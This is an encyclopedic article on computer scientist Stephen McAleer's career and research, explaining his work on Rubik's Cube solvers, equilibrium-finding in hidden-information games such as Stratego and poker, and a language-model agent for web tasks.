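# Stephen McAleer: career and research from UC Irvine to Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI and Anthropic

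## The career in outline and the ideas behind the research

Stephen McAleer is an American-trained computer scientist who works on the safety of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and other tools to carry out tasks with many steps. MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, lists him as a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He studies how to align and control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He first trained for a career in finance, then spent several years at universities building programs that learn to solve puzzles and play games. He worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

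The dates below come from McAleer's CV, written early in his time at Carnegie Mellon University, except for the last two entries, which come from the MATS profile.

| Years | Place | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Arizona State University | Bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics |
| Summers of 2015 and 2016 | Goldman Sachs, New York | Summer analyst |
| From 2017 | University of California, Irvine | PhD under Pierre Baldi (finished in 2021 or 2022) |
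| Summer 2019 | Intel AI, San Diego | Research intern |
| 2021 | DeepMind, remote | Research intern under Laurent Orseau and Marc Lanctot |
| From 2022 | Carnegie Mellon University | Postdoctoral researcher under Tuomas Sandholm |
| After Carnegie Mellon | OpenAI | Researcher |
| Current | Anthropic | Member of Technical Staff |

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey McAleer co-wrote with Bighashdel, Wang and others, still listed him at Carnegie Mellon in March 2024, which suggests that he moved to OpenAI later.

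### From finance to AI

For most of his time at Arizona State, McAleer was preparing for a career in banking. His CV lists three years as president of a student training programme in investment banking, and a year leading 15 students in an investment programme that oversaw $750,000. He spent two summers at Goldman Sachs, the first rotating between the private equity and real estate groups, and the second in the group that covers financial technology and insurance. He could already program. In 2013 he wrote an iPhone app for an engineering firm, then another, for a university institute, that let users compare the evolutionary trees of different species.

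According to UC Irvine's June 2018 news article *ICS Researchers Advance Machine Learning with Self-Taught Algorithm*, McAleer's interest in AI began with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. He decided to leave finance only after AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat the world champion.

UC Irvine did not say when McAleer made the decision, but his CV narrows it down. His last finance job was in the summer of 2016, and during 2016–2017 he worked in two research labs at Arizona State. In Yezhou Yang's lab he studied computer vision and deep generative models (neural networks that produce new data such as images), and in Huan Liu's he applied deep learning to biology. He also founded a student club for banking and consulting in 2016, so his finance and research careers seem to have overlapped for a while. After graduating,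 he spent the summer of 2017 in Adama, Ethiopia, leading an effort to bring CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course, to the country's universities. By that autumn he was a teaching assistant at UC Irvine.

### Where the records disagree

McAleer's doctorate is in computer science, but he began it in statistics. An early homepage described him as a "second year Statistics PhD student" under Baldi, and *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) gives his address as the Department of Statistics. His CV omits this and lists computer science from 2017 onwards. His teaching gives a weak indication of when he switched. He assisted on four statistics courses up to autumn 2018, then on a computer science course about deep reinforcement learning in spring 2019, but graduate students sometimes teach outside their own department.

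The years of the degrees also differ. The CV lists the master's degree from 2017 to 2019 and the PhD from 2017 to 2021. McAleer's dissertation, *Sequential Decision Making in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Domains* (2022), gives 2021 for the master's degree and 2022 for the PhD, and lists him as a research assistant at UC Irvine until 2022. For the PhD, 2022 looks safer, because he submitted the dissertation for the degree and the University of California's online archive also dates it to that year. The CV may count from when he finished the research, but that is a guess. Both dates for the master's degree come from McAleer, and it is hard to choose between them.

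A smaller mismatch concerns the date of McAleer's postdoctoral funding. The Computing Research Association's *Announcing the 2021 Computing Innovation Fellows* (2021) lists him among 69 new fellows chosen from 238 applications, but his CV dates the award to 2022. Most likely, the committee chose him in 2021 and he took up the post the next year. The fellowships, which had strong support from the US National Science Foundation, paid for two-year research posts when the pandemic had disrupted academic hiring.

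The CIFellows programme lists his project as "Finding Nash Equilibria in Large Two-Player Games". The ideas in that title recur in most of his academic work.

### Reinforcement learning and policies

On his Carnegie Mellon homepage, McAleer summed up his interests as "algorithms for robust sequential decision-making". A decision problem is sequential when each action changes the situation for the next one. A good choice must therefore take later steps into account, and a move that looks poor now may turn out to help ten moves later.

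Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time, where the reward is a number the program receives after each action. To solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, the program starts from a scrambled cube and repeatedly picks one of twelve moves, turning any of the six faces in either direction. In the scoring that McAleer and colleagues used, a move that solves the cube earns 1 and any other move earns −1. A three-move solution therefore totals −1 and a five-move solution totals −3, so maximising the total reward favours short solutions.

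A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For the cube, it assigns a move to every arrangement. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, too many for any computer to store in a table, so McAleer and colleagues used a neural network that takes in an arrangement and outputs a probability for each of the twelve moves. Training changes the policy by adjusting the network's internal numbers. During training, the program has to divide its effort between trying new actions and repeating those that have worked so far.

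All of this assumes that the world behaves the same way each time, as a cube does. If an opponent is also learning, a strategy that won before may stop working. McAleer wrote in the introduction to his dissertation that the environment then keeps changing from the point of view of any one learner, and that game theory offers a way to deal with this in one class of games.

### Zero-sum games and hidden information

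In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. The second player's payoffs are the same as the first player's with the sign reversed. With one point for a win, the first player's payoffs are as follows.

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
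| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Chess and Go are also zero-sum, and in both games the players can see the whole position. In an imperfect-information game, some information is hidden from players. A poker player does not know the opponent's cards. In Stratego, a board game that comes up repeatedly in McAleer's work, players can see where the opposing pieces are but not which piece is which.

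In a game with hidden information, the player does not know the true position, so a policy can depend only on the player's information state, which is everything the player knows at a decision point. Positions that the player cannot tell apart share one information state. Leduc poker, a toy version of poker that researchers use for testing, is an example. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king, and each player starts with one private card. A player with a king knows that the opponent holds a jack, a queen or the other king. These positions have different prospects, but the policy has to treat them the same way because the player cannot tell which one is real.

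*On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) adds the condition that all positions sharing an information state must have the same legal actions. Otherwise, a player could tell the positions apart by the available moves. Game theorists often say "information set" instead of "information state", which McAleer's papers shorten to "infostate".

Even Leduc poker has 936 information states, according to *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to particular opponents. A policy for a game of that size still fits in a table, with one row for each information state and a probability for each legal action. The probabilities matter because a poker player who bets only on strong cards soon gives those cards away. Good play therefore includes some bluffing, which has to be unpredictable. Writers on games usually say "strategy" where writers on reinforcement learning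 say "policy", and McAleer uses both.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which wins one point every round. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and scissors half the time, the best response is rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors, for an average of half a point per round. Finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because an opponent whose strategy is fixed is part of the environment.

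A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) writes the condition as

u_i(σ*) ≥ u_i(σ_i, σ*_−i)

for every player i and every strategy σ_i that the player might try. Here σ* is the equilibrium, u_i is player i's average payoff, and σ*_−i stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. In words, each player is already playing a best response to the others.

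In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Nobody can beat this mix on average. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then scores s − p on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper scores r − s and scissors scores p − r. A player who mixes the three evenly gets a third of their sum, which is zero whatever r, p and s are because every term cancels.

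Always playing rock has no such protection, since an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every round. Exploitability measures this weakness by how much best-responding opponents can gain against a strategy. McAleer defines it for a pair of strategies as the average of what the best responses to each of them earn. If both players always play rock, each best response earns 1, so the exploitability is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The same calculation gives these results for some other strategies, again with both players using the same one.

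| Strategy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Half rock, half scissors | Rock | 1/2 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | Paper | 1/4 |
| A third of each | Any move | 0 |

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This makes it useful for evaluating programs that play games too big to solve completely. Such a program will not reach zero, but researchers can track its exploitability as it falls during training, and they call the strategies an approximate equilibrium once it drops below some small threshold. Some researchers leave out the halving, so published figures may not be directly comparable. OpenSpiel, a widely used software library for this research, reports the full sum as NashConv, and *StratFormer* divides it by two to get a figure per player.

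An unexploitable strategy is safe but not necessarily the most profitable. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of an opponent who always plays rock. The even mix still earns nothing on average against this opponent, while always playing paper earns a point a round. But a player who switches to paper can be exploited by scissors. Whether the safety is worth the lost profit depends on how capable the opponent is, and the case for equilibrium play seems good against strong or unknown opponents.

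The case also depends on the kind of game. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that finding one is much harder in some games than in others. Two-player zero-sum games have algorithms whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the game. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. In a three-player game, an equilibrium also gives a weaker guarantee, because two opponents can both change their play and the definition covers only one player changing alone. The restriction to "two-player" games in the title of McAleer's fellowship project is therefore important. The project is still difficult because the games are "large", and even a method that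 is fast relative to the size of the game is hopeless if the game has more positions than a computer can visit.

Reinforcement learning can cope with very large problems, but two programs that use it to learn best responses to each other may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player starts with rock, the best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. The sequence repeats without ever reaching the even mix of the three moves.

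## Solving puzzles and hidden-information games at UC Irvine

McAleer's dissertation combines three studies he did under Pierre Baldi, one on the Rubik's Cube and two on finding equilibria in games with hidden information. He shared first authorship of the cube papers with Forest Agostinelli and Alexander Shmakov, and of Pipeline PSRO, the earlier game study, with J.B. Lanier. Roy Fox co-wrote both game studies, and Kevin Wang co-wrote the later one, XDO. McAleer's CV lists Shmakov and Wang as undergraduates he mentored, and Lanier as a master's student.

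### Learning the Rubik's Cube backwards

According to UC Irvine's news article, Shmakov had the idea of solving the cube without human data. McAleer at first thought it impossible, "since there are so many states and only one reward state". A program learning by ordinary trial and error needs differences in reward. In Go, one player wins every game, so even random play gives a program something to learn from. A program that twists a scrambled cube at random will almost never solve it. When it fails, every move earns −1, so it has no evidence that any move is better than another.

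McAleer changed his mind after talking to one of AlphaGo's developers, who made him realise that the team could combine a neural network with search, as AlphaGo did. To get around the missing rewards, they started from the solved cube, whose value is certain, and scrambled it. A cube one turn from solved is easy because one of its twelve moves solves it. Once the network's estimates are accurate for those cubes, they help with cubes two turns away, since one of the twelve moves leads to a cube one turn from solved. Accurate estimates spread to more scrambled cubes in the same way.

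The 2018 version of this training method is called Autodidactic Iteration. The network takes in an arrangement and outputs an estimate of how good it is, called the value, and a probability for each move, called the policy. For each training cube, the program tries all twelve moves, runs the network on the results and finds the move with the highest sum of reward and estimated value. That sum becomes the training target for the cube's value, and the move becomes the target for the policy. Training sometimes diverged or settled on a useless answer until McAleer and colleagues gave more weight to cubes near the solution. A cube that took d scrambling moves to produce got a weight of 1/d. Training took 44 hours on a machine with three graphics processors (GPUs) and used about 8 billion cubes, counting repeats.

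The network's estimates contain errors, so the program searches ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences from the scrambled cube. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have rarely been tried or that have led to high values. Game-playing programs usually average the values found beyond a move, but a cube has no opponent, so this version keeps only the highest value. When the search reaches the solved cube, a final pass through the tree removes unnecessary moves from the solution.

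This solver, DeepCube, solved all 640 test cubes, with a median solution of 30 moves. Its median time was ten minutes per cube, while the Kociemba solver, which people designed using the cube's mathematics, took less than a second. But DeepCube's solution was at least as short as Kociemba's in 55% of cases.

### DeepCubeA

The team's next solver, DeepCubeA, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Its network has a simpler job, which is to estimate how many moves remain. If J(s) is the estimate for arrangement s, training pushes it towards

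J(s) = min over moves a of [1 + J(s after a)],

with J fixed at 0 for the solved cube. A cube one turn away gets 1 + 0 = 1. A cube two turns away gets 1 + 1 = 2, because its best move leads to a cube with an estimate of 1. This procedure is a form of value iteration, a standard method that would normally store J in a table. The training cubes had between 1 and 30 scrambling moves, and 26 quarter turns are enough to solve any cube.

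DeepCubeA also replaced the tree search with weighted A* search. A* keeps a list of arrangements that it has reached but not yet explored, and goes next to the one with the lowest score

f = λg + h,

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is the network's estimate of the number left. Lowering λ from 1 makes the search care less about the moves already made. It then tends to explore fewer arrangements but find longer solutions. For the cube, the team set λ to 0.6 and explored 10,000 arrangements at a time, so that several GPUs could share the work.

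The main alternative was a solver that uses pattern databases, which are large lookup tables that give the exact number of moves needed to solve part of the puzzle, such as the edge pieces. Solving the whole puzzle takes at least that many moves, so a search that relies on this number can guarantee a shortest solution. McAleer compared the two solvers on 1,000 heavily scrambled cubes and on three known cubes that need the maximum of 26 moves.

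| Measure | DeepCubeA | Pattern-database solver |
|---|---|---|
| Test cubes solved with a shortest solution | 60.3% | 100% |
| Average solution length | 21.50 moves | 20.67 moves |
| Average time per test cube | 24.2 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Average time on the three 26-move cubes | 18.8 seconds | 13,561 seconds |
| Memory for the network or tables | 0.06 GB | 182 GB |

DeepCubeA solved every test cube. When its solution wasn't the shortest possible, it was usually two moves too long (36.4% of all cubes) and otherwise four. On typical cubes, the pattern-database solver found better solutions and was about ten times faster, though it relied on a good deal of group theory and had to prove that its solutions were the shortest. For a more direct comparison, McAleer replaced the network with an older pattern database in the same weighted search, and DeepCubeA found shorter solutions in less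 time.

DeepCubeA's other advantage was that it worked on different puzzles. With small adjustments, it solved every test case of several sliding-tile puzzles, the light-switching puzzle Lights Out and the box-pushing game Sokoban. On the 24-tile puzzle, it found a shortest solution 97% of the time and took 19 seconds on average, while pattern databases took over an hour. It did much worse on the 17 hardest positions of the 15-tile puzzle, where only 17.6% of its solutions were the shortest. The method also relies on random backward moves reaching difficult positions, which McAleer says would rarely happen in peg solitaire.

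*Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the two cube solvers a breakthrough in learning to solve the puzzle. That seems fair if the emphasis is on learning, since computers could already solve the cube quickly using human-designed methods.

### From rock to the even mix

In the summer of 2019, McAleer interned at Intel AI, where he worked on reinforcement learning with several learners. This work probably led to a 2020 conference paper on training cooperative teams, which he wrote with Shauharda Khadka, Somdeb Majumdar and others; his dissertation thanks Khadka and Majumdar for help during his internships. His own research then turned to competitive two-player games.

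The double oracle algorithm, from 2003, avoids the endless cycle of best responses in rock-paper-scissors by keeping every strategy found so far. In each round, it finds the equilibrium of a small game restricted to this population of strategies. It then looks for a best response to that equilibrium in the full game and adds it to the population. If both players start with only rock, the algorithm runs as follows.

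| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | No strategy gains anything |

The algorithm stops in the third round with an exploitability of zero.

The "oracle" in the name is a procedure that returns a perfect best response, which nobody has for a game the size of Stratego. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response. The population then consists of neural networks, and the program estimates the small game's payoffs by having them play each other.

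PSRO is slow because every round requires a complete training run, which must wait for the previous one to finish. Each new network may also have to relearn basic skills, such as picking out the important features of the board. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) set out to run this training in parallel while keeping PSRO's guarantee of reaching an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose three computers are available. The first trains a policy against the equilibrium mix of the population of finished policies. The second trains against a mix that also includes the first computer's unfinished policy, and the third against a mix that includes both unfinished policies. When the first policy stops improving, the program freezes it and adds it to the population. The second policy then moves to the first position, where all its opponents are frozen, and a new policy starts in the last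 position.

The guarantee still holds because, as in PSRO, no policy can join the population until it has trained against a fixed mix of finished policies. The earlier training only gives the policy a head start. Three computers will not make the process three times faster, because some of that earlier training goes into beating opponents that are still changing.

Earlier attempts to run PSRO in parallel had lost the guarantee. Rectified PSRO, for example, trains each policy only against opponents that it already beats or ties with. McAleer and his co-authors showed that it fails in a small game, rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that wins 2/5 of a point against each of the others. Starting from rock, Rectified PSRO finds paper and then scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors, to which the best response is rock. Paper and scissors get stuck in the same way,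 so the algorithm stops without finding the fourth move, even though that move beats the other three. Double oracle would find it at once, because it is the best response to an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors.

In the six-card toy game Leduc poker, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simple parallel version of PSRO. The larger test was Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces instead of the usual 40. After 820,000 training games, according to McAleer's dissertation, the program won 81% of its games against the bot Asmodeus, 70% against Celsius, 69% against Vixen and 65% against Celsius1.1, an average of 71%. No other existing bots could play Barrage, so it was the strongest program at the time. But earlier bots could not beat even intermediate human players, and the team did not test Pipeline PSRO against top humans.

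### Mixing at every decision

Pipeline PSRO did not fix another weakness of PSRO. A pure strategy specifies one action for every information state. If players are in one of k games of rock-paper-scissors and learn which one before they move, a pure strategy has to cover every game, for example "rock in game 1, scissors in game 2". There are 3^k pure strategies but only 3k actions, so ten games give 59,049 pure strategies and 30 actions.

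PSRO draws one plan at the start and follows it throughout, so changing how often it plays rock in one game also changes what it plays in the others. In principle, three plans played with equal probability would be enough: always rock, always paper and always scissors. But PSRO adds whichever plan does best against the current mix, and that plan may combine different moves in a way that needs further plans to balance it. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *XDO* with two games of rock-paper-scissors, where one player picks the game and the other needs a plan for both. PSRO added all nine of the second player's plans in 122 of 150 runs.

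Their alternative, Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO), lets the player combine parts of different plans. At each information state, the small game allows any action that at least one strategy in the population takes there. If the population contains "rock, rock" and "paper, scissors", the player can mix rock and paper in the first game and, separately, rock and scissors in the second. XDO solves this small game with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm that plays the game repeatedly and shifts probability at each information state towards actions that would have done better.

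A best response can beat the solution of the small game only by using an action that the small game lacks. Every round except the last therefore adds at least one new action, so the number of rounds XDO needs grows at most in proportion to the number of information states. For PSRO, the number of rounds grows exponentially in the worst case, and some games reach that worst case. XDO can also do better than its bound. For example, if chance picks one of k copies of a matching game with n actions each, XDO finishes within 2n rounds, however large k is.

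In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. It reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds. (The XDO paper does not halve exploitability as *Pipeline PSRO* does, so its figures are on a different scale.)

Counting rounds makes XDO look more efficient than it is, because solving its small game takes more work. In ordinary Leduc poker, the small game grew to about 85% of the size of the full one, and XDO did about as well as CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that works on the whole game. XDO did better when the team duplicated every action, because it mostly left out the copies and needed only about 43% of the full game. It seems best suited to games with many possible actions where good play uses only a few of them.

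In a follow-up paper, *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), Tang, Dinh, McAleer and colleagues found a more serious problem with a version of XDO that halves the permitted error each time the small game grows. CFR's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The total work can therefore grow exponentially even though the number of rounds does not. Their replacement, Periodic Double Oracle, avoids this exponential growth by looking for new best responses at set intervals instead of waiting for a precise solution.

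For games too large for tables, the XDO team built a neural version, NXDO, which chooses one of its trained policies to make each move. It beat PSRO in a version of Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action, and in a game where players choose from a continuous range of numbers. It was less competitive in ordinary Leduc poker because solving the small game took too long.

### DeepNash and the DeepMind internship

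Lanctot, the researcher behind PSRO, was one of McAleer's advisers during the 2021 internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this period McAleer worked with Laurent Orseau and others on a paper about training programs to prove theorems. DeepNash, a program for the full game of Stratego that appeared in *Science* in 2022, is much better known. McAleer is eleventh of the paper's 34 authors, and Julien Perolat, Bart de Vylder and Karl Tuyls led the work. McAleer lists it among his representative papers, but it was a large team's project, unlike the dissertation studies.

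DeepNash does not build a population of policies. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) considered methods like PSRO too slow and memory-intensive because such methods may need an enormous number of policies. The researchers also ruled out search because each player in Stratego can set up the pieces in about 10⁶⁶ ways, too many for existing search methods to handle.

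DeepNash instead learns by playing against itself, with a change to the rewards that stops it from going round in circles. The method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, starts from a reference policy. If player i takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's reward becomes

r − η log(π_i(a) / ref_i(a)) + η log(π_−i(b) / ref_−i(b)),

where r is the ordinary reward, π_i and π_−i are the two players' current policies, ref_i and ref_−i are their reference policies, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player who takes an action more often than the reference policy does pays a penalty, which goes to the opponent. With this pull towards the reference, learning settles at a stable point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

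In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Perolat and his co-authors started both players at 99.9% heads. At the first stable point, one player chose heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Further repetitions bring the players closer to equilibrium.

This has been proven to work for small games. In Stratego, computing a best response is infeasible, so nobody can measure how exploitable DeepNash is. The evidence for its strength comes from matches. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego bots, including the four that Pipeline PSRO had faced in Barrage. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the online platform Gravon and won 42, which placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also learned to bluff. In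 one game it chased a strong piece with a low-ranked Scout, as if the Scout were its highest-ranked piece, and the opponent lost a Spy trying to capture it.

A much cheaper Stratego program, Ataraxos, has since beaten Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It combines self-play with search and cost a few thousand dollars to train. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to reach superhuman level in the real-time strategy game Generals.io after seven days of training on four GPUs.

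## Game solving and language-model agents at Carnegie Mellon

At Carnegie Mellon, McAleer worked under Tuomas Sandholm, whose poker programs had beaten top professionals, Libratus in two-player games and Pluribus in six-player games. McAleer and Sandholm taught a course on computational game solving in autumn 2023. According to CIFellows, McAleer's fellowship project included machine learning for market design as well as work on equilibria. The fellowship also ended up supporting his work on language models.

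### Learning from regret

Every superhuman poker program also uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the algorithm that solves the small games inside XDO. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by taking it than by following the current policy. After each round, CFR adds each action's regret to a running total. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

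Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors starts with the even mix, and the opponent plays rock and then scissors.

| Action | Regret in round 1 | Regret in round 2 | Total | Probability in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The even mix earns nothing on average in round 1, and paper would have earned 1, so paper has a regret of 1. No other action has a positive total regret, so the player chooses paper in round 2 and loses a point to scissors. Rock would have won a point, so it has a regret of 2.

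The policy may keep changing from round to round, but if both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. After T rounds, the exploitability of these average policies is at most proportional to 1/√T.

In longer games, CFR keeps separate regret totals for each information state. It weights these regrets by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that state, leaving out the probability of the player's own moves. The weighting is called "counterfactual" because it assumes the player was trying to reach the state. Without this assumption, the program would learn nothing about states its current policy avoids.

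### Why rare events cause trouble

CFR has to visit every position in a game, which is impossible for one as large as Stratego. Monte Carlo CFR, a 2009 variant, learns from samples instead. The version that needs the least computation plays a single game to the end and updates only the information states along the way. Some states come up far more often than others, so the program divides each result by the probability of sampling it, a form of importance sampling.

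The correction gives the right answer on average, but individual estimates can be far off. Suppose an action always earns 1, but the program tries it in only one game in a hundred. The correction counts each of those games as 100 and every other game as 0. The mean is 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99. Even after 10,000 games, the average is typically off by about 0.1. The errors are much larger in longer games because the probabilities of the moves multiply. If a player makes ten moves and picks each at random from ten options, the correction multiplies the result by ten billion.

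A neural network has trouble learning from numbers that are nearly always zero and occasionally enormous. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, set out to remove the weights altogether. The method they replaced estimates the value of an information state s from one sampled game as

(1 / b(h)) × (π(h→z) / b(h→z)) × u(z),

where h is the actual position in s that the game passed through, z is the end of the game and u(z) is the player's payoff. The probability that the player's sampled moves lead to h is b(h). The second fraction compares how likely the player's remaining moves are under the current policy, π, and under the sampling policy, b. Either fraction can become very large.

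ESCHER estimates the regret directly:

r(s, a) = q(h, a) − Σ π(s, a′) q(h, a′).

Here q(h, a) is a neural network's estimate of the average payoff if the player takes action a in position h and both players then follow their current policies. The sum runs over all legal actions a′ and gives the value of the current policy. Suppose q is 2 for calling a bet and −1 for folding, and the player chooses each half the time. The current policy is worth 0.5, so the regret is 1.5 for calling and −1.5 for folding.

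The network q is a history value function, so its input is everything that has happened in the game, including information hidden from each player. Using this hidden information is fair because the program controls both sides during training, and the policy it learns still depends only on the information state.

Using q removes the second fraction. The first fraction corrects for how often the program visits s, which normally changes as the policy improves. ESCHER keeps this constant by having the learning player follow a fixed policy while the opponent follows its current one. In the experiments, the fixed policy picked actions uniformly at random. The average estimate is then w(s) times the true regret, where w(s) is the probability that the fixed policy's moves lead to s. This factor is the same for every action in s in every round, so it cancels when the program turns total regrets into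 probabilities.

When ESCHER uses tables and a perfect value function, it provably approaches a Nash equilibrium with high probability. The guarantee weakens as the smallest w(s) shrinks, so states the program rarely visits can still slow learning, even though they no longer produce huge numbers. Errors in q also limit how close the final policy can get to equilibrium.

### How well ESCHER played

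McAleer and colleagues mainly compared their method with DREAM, a 2020 method that already used a history value function to reduce noise but kept the importance weights. They measured the variance of both methods' regret estimates in hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game where players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

| Game | Variance with ESCHER | Variance with DREAM |
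|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4 × 4 board | 0.18 | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5 × 5 board | 0.13 | 530 million |

Most of the difference comes from dropping the weights for reaching each state. A version that dropped them but otherwise used the value function as DREAM does had variances between 41 and 330, because it still divided by the probabilities of sampled actions.

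The team could not calculate exploitability exactly in games this large, so it had the programs play each other. A third program used neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. ESCHER was about as good as the other two at phantom tic-tac-toe and beat both at 5 × 5 dark Hex. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won over 90% of its games against each.

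ESCHER beat DREAM and NFSP at dark chess, but those two did no better than a player choosing moves at random. All three programs saw only the current view of the board, with no memory of earlier moves, and the team did not expect any of them to play well. The result is weak evidence that ESCHER plays dark chess well, but better evidence that it can learn something in a game where the older methods learn almost nothing.

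Lower variance mattered less in small games. In Leduc poker, Battleship and Liar's Dice, the team used tables and exact values instead of neural networks, and ESCHER's exploitability was comparable to that of the older methods. This fits the team's explanation that noisy estimates are most harmful when a neural network has to learn from them.

### Agents that use a computer

On his Carnegie Mellon homepage, McAleer wrote that he eventually wanted to build an agent that could do "any task that a human can perform on a computer". In his best-known attempt, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023), Kim, Baldi and McAleer wrote instructions that let existing OpenAI language models operate a web page without further training.

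Their method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), has a model find problems with its own answer and then write a better one. In one example, the model had to calculate a family's total monthly income. Valerie earns $5,000, which is half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice as much as the two of them combined. The model first gave the mother's $30,000 as the total. When it reviewed the answer, it added the incomes of Valerie and her brother, which it had left out, and corrected the total to $45,000.

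For computer tasks, the agent works as follows.

1. The model writes a plan, criticises it and writes an improved version.
2. At each step, it uses the plan to propose the next action.
3. It rewrites the action to fit the current page, which it receives as HTML code. "Click on the email from Bob", for example, becomes a click on a specific element of the page.
4. If the action is not in a format that the computer accepts, the model rewrites it, up to three times.

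Kim and colleagues tested their agent on 55 of the small simulated web tasks in MiniWoB++, such as filling in forms, forwarding emails and ticking boxes. The prompt included about two demonstrations per task. CC-Net, the strongest earlier system, was trained with reinforcement learning and 2.4 million human demonstrations, about 23,000 per task.

Success rates varied widely between tasks, averaging about 91% with GPT-3.5 and 94% when GPT-4 handled some of the tasks. Only CC-Net scored higher overall, and in some tasks it could choose text from a prepared list. Without that list, it scored 6% lower than the RCI agent.

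| Task | RCI agent | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file by typing commands | 100% | 0% |
| Tick a large number of boxes | 94% | 71% |
| Use an autocomplete menu | 58% | 100% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 56% | 83% |
| Guess a number using feedback | 20% | 100% |

The agent was bad at thinking ahead. In tic-tac-toe, it failed to block an opponent who was one move from winning. In the guessing game, it planned to try every digit in order, which could take more than 50 steps, and it sometimes lost its place.

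The choice of tasks probably favored the agent. Kim and colleagues left out several tasks, such as booking a flight, because the HTML was too long for the models, and shortened some email and social media tasks for the same reason. They also added a few, including the file deletion, because CC-Net did badly on them. The agent needed so few demonstrations that these choices don't undermine the main result, but the small differences in average score mean little.

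It is also unclear how much the self-criticism helped. Success fell when the team removed any of the agent's main stages, but without the planning stage, the agent lost both the plan and the criticism. In separate tests on reasoning problems, RCI raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78% to 85%, but the program used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, accuracy fell to 73%, and RCI did worse than a single attempt on seven of the eight sets of problems. The models often generated criticism of answers that were already right.

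*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023), by other researchers, used the method as one of three representative web agents and found that the best number of revisions varied between tasks.

The scores are now of historical interest because the experiments, run between January and March 2023, used models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The agent also could not see images or do much beyond clicking and typing.

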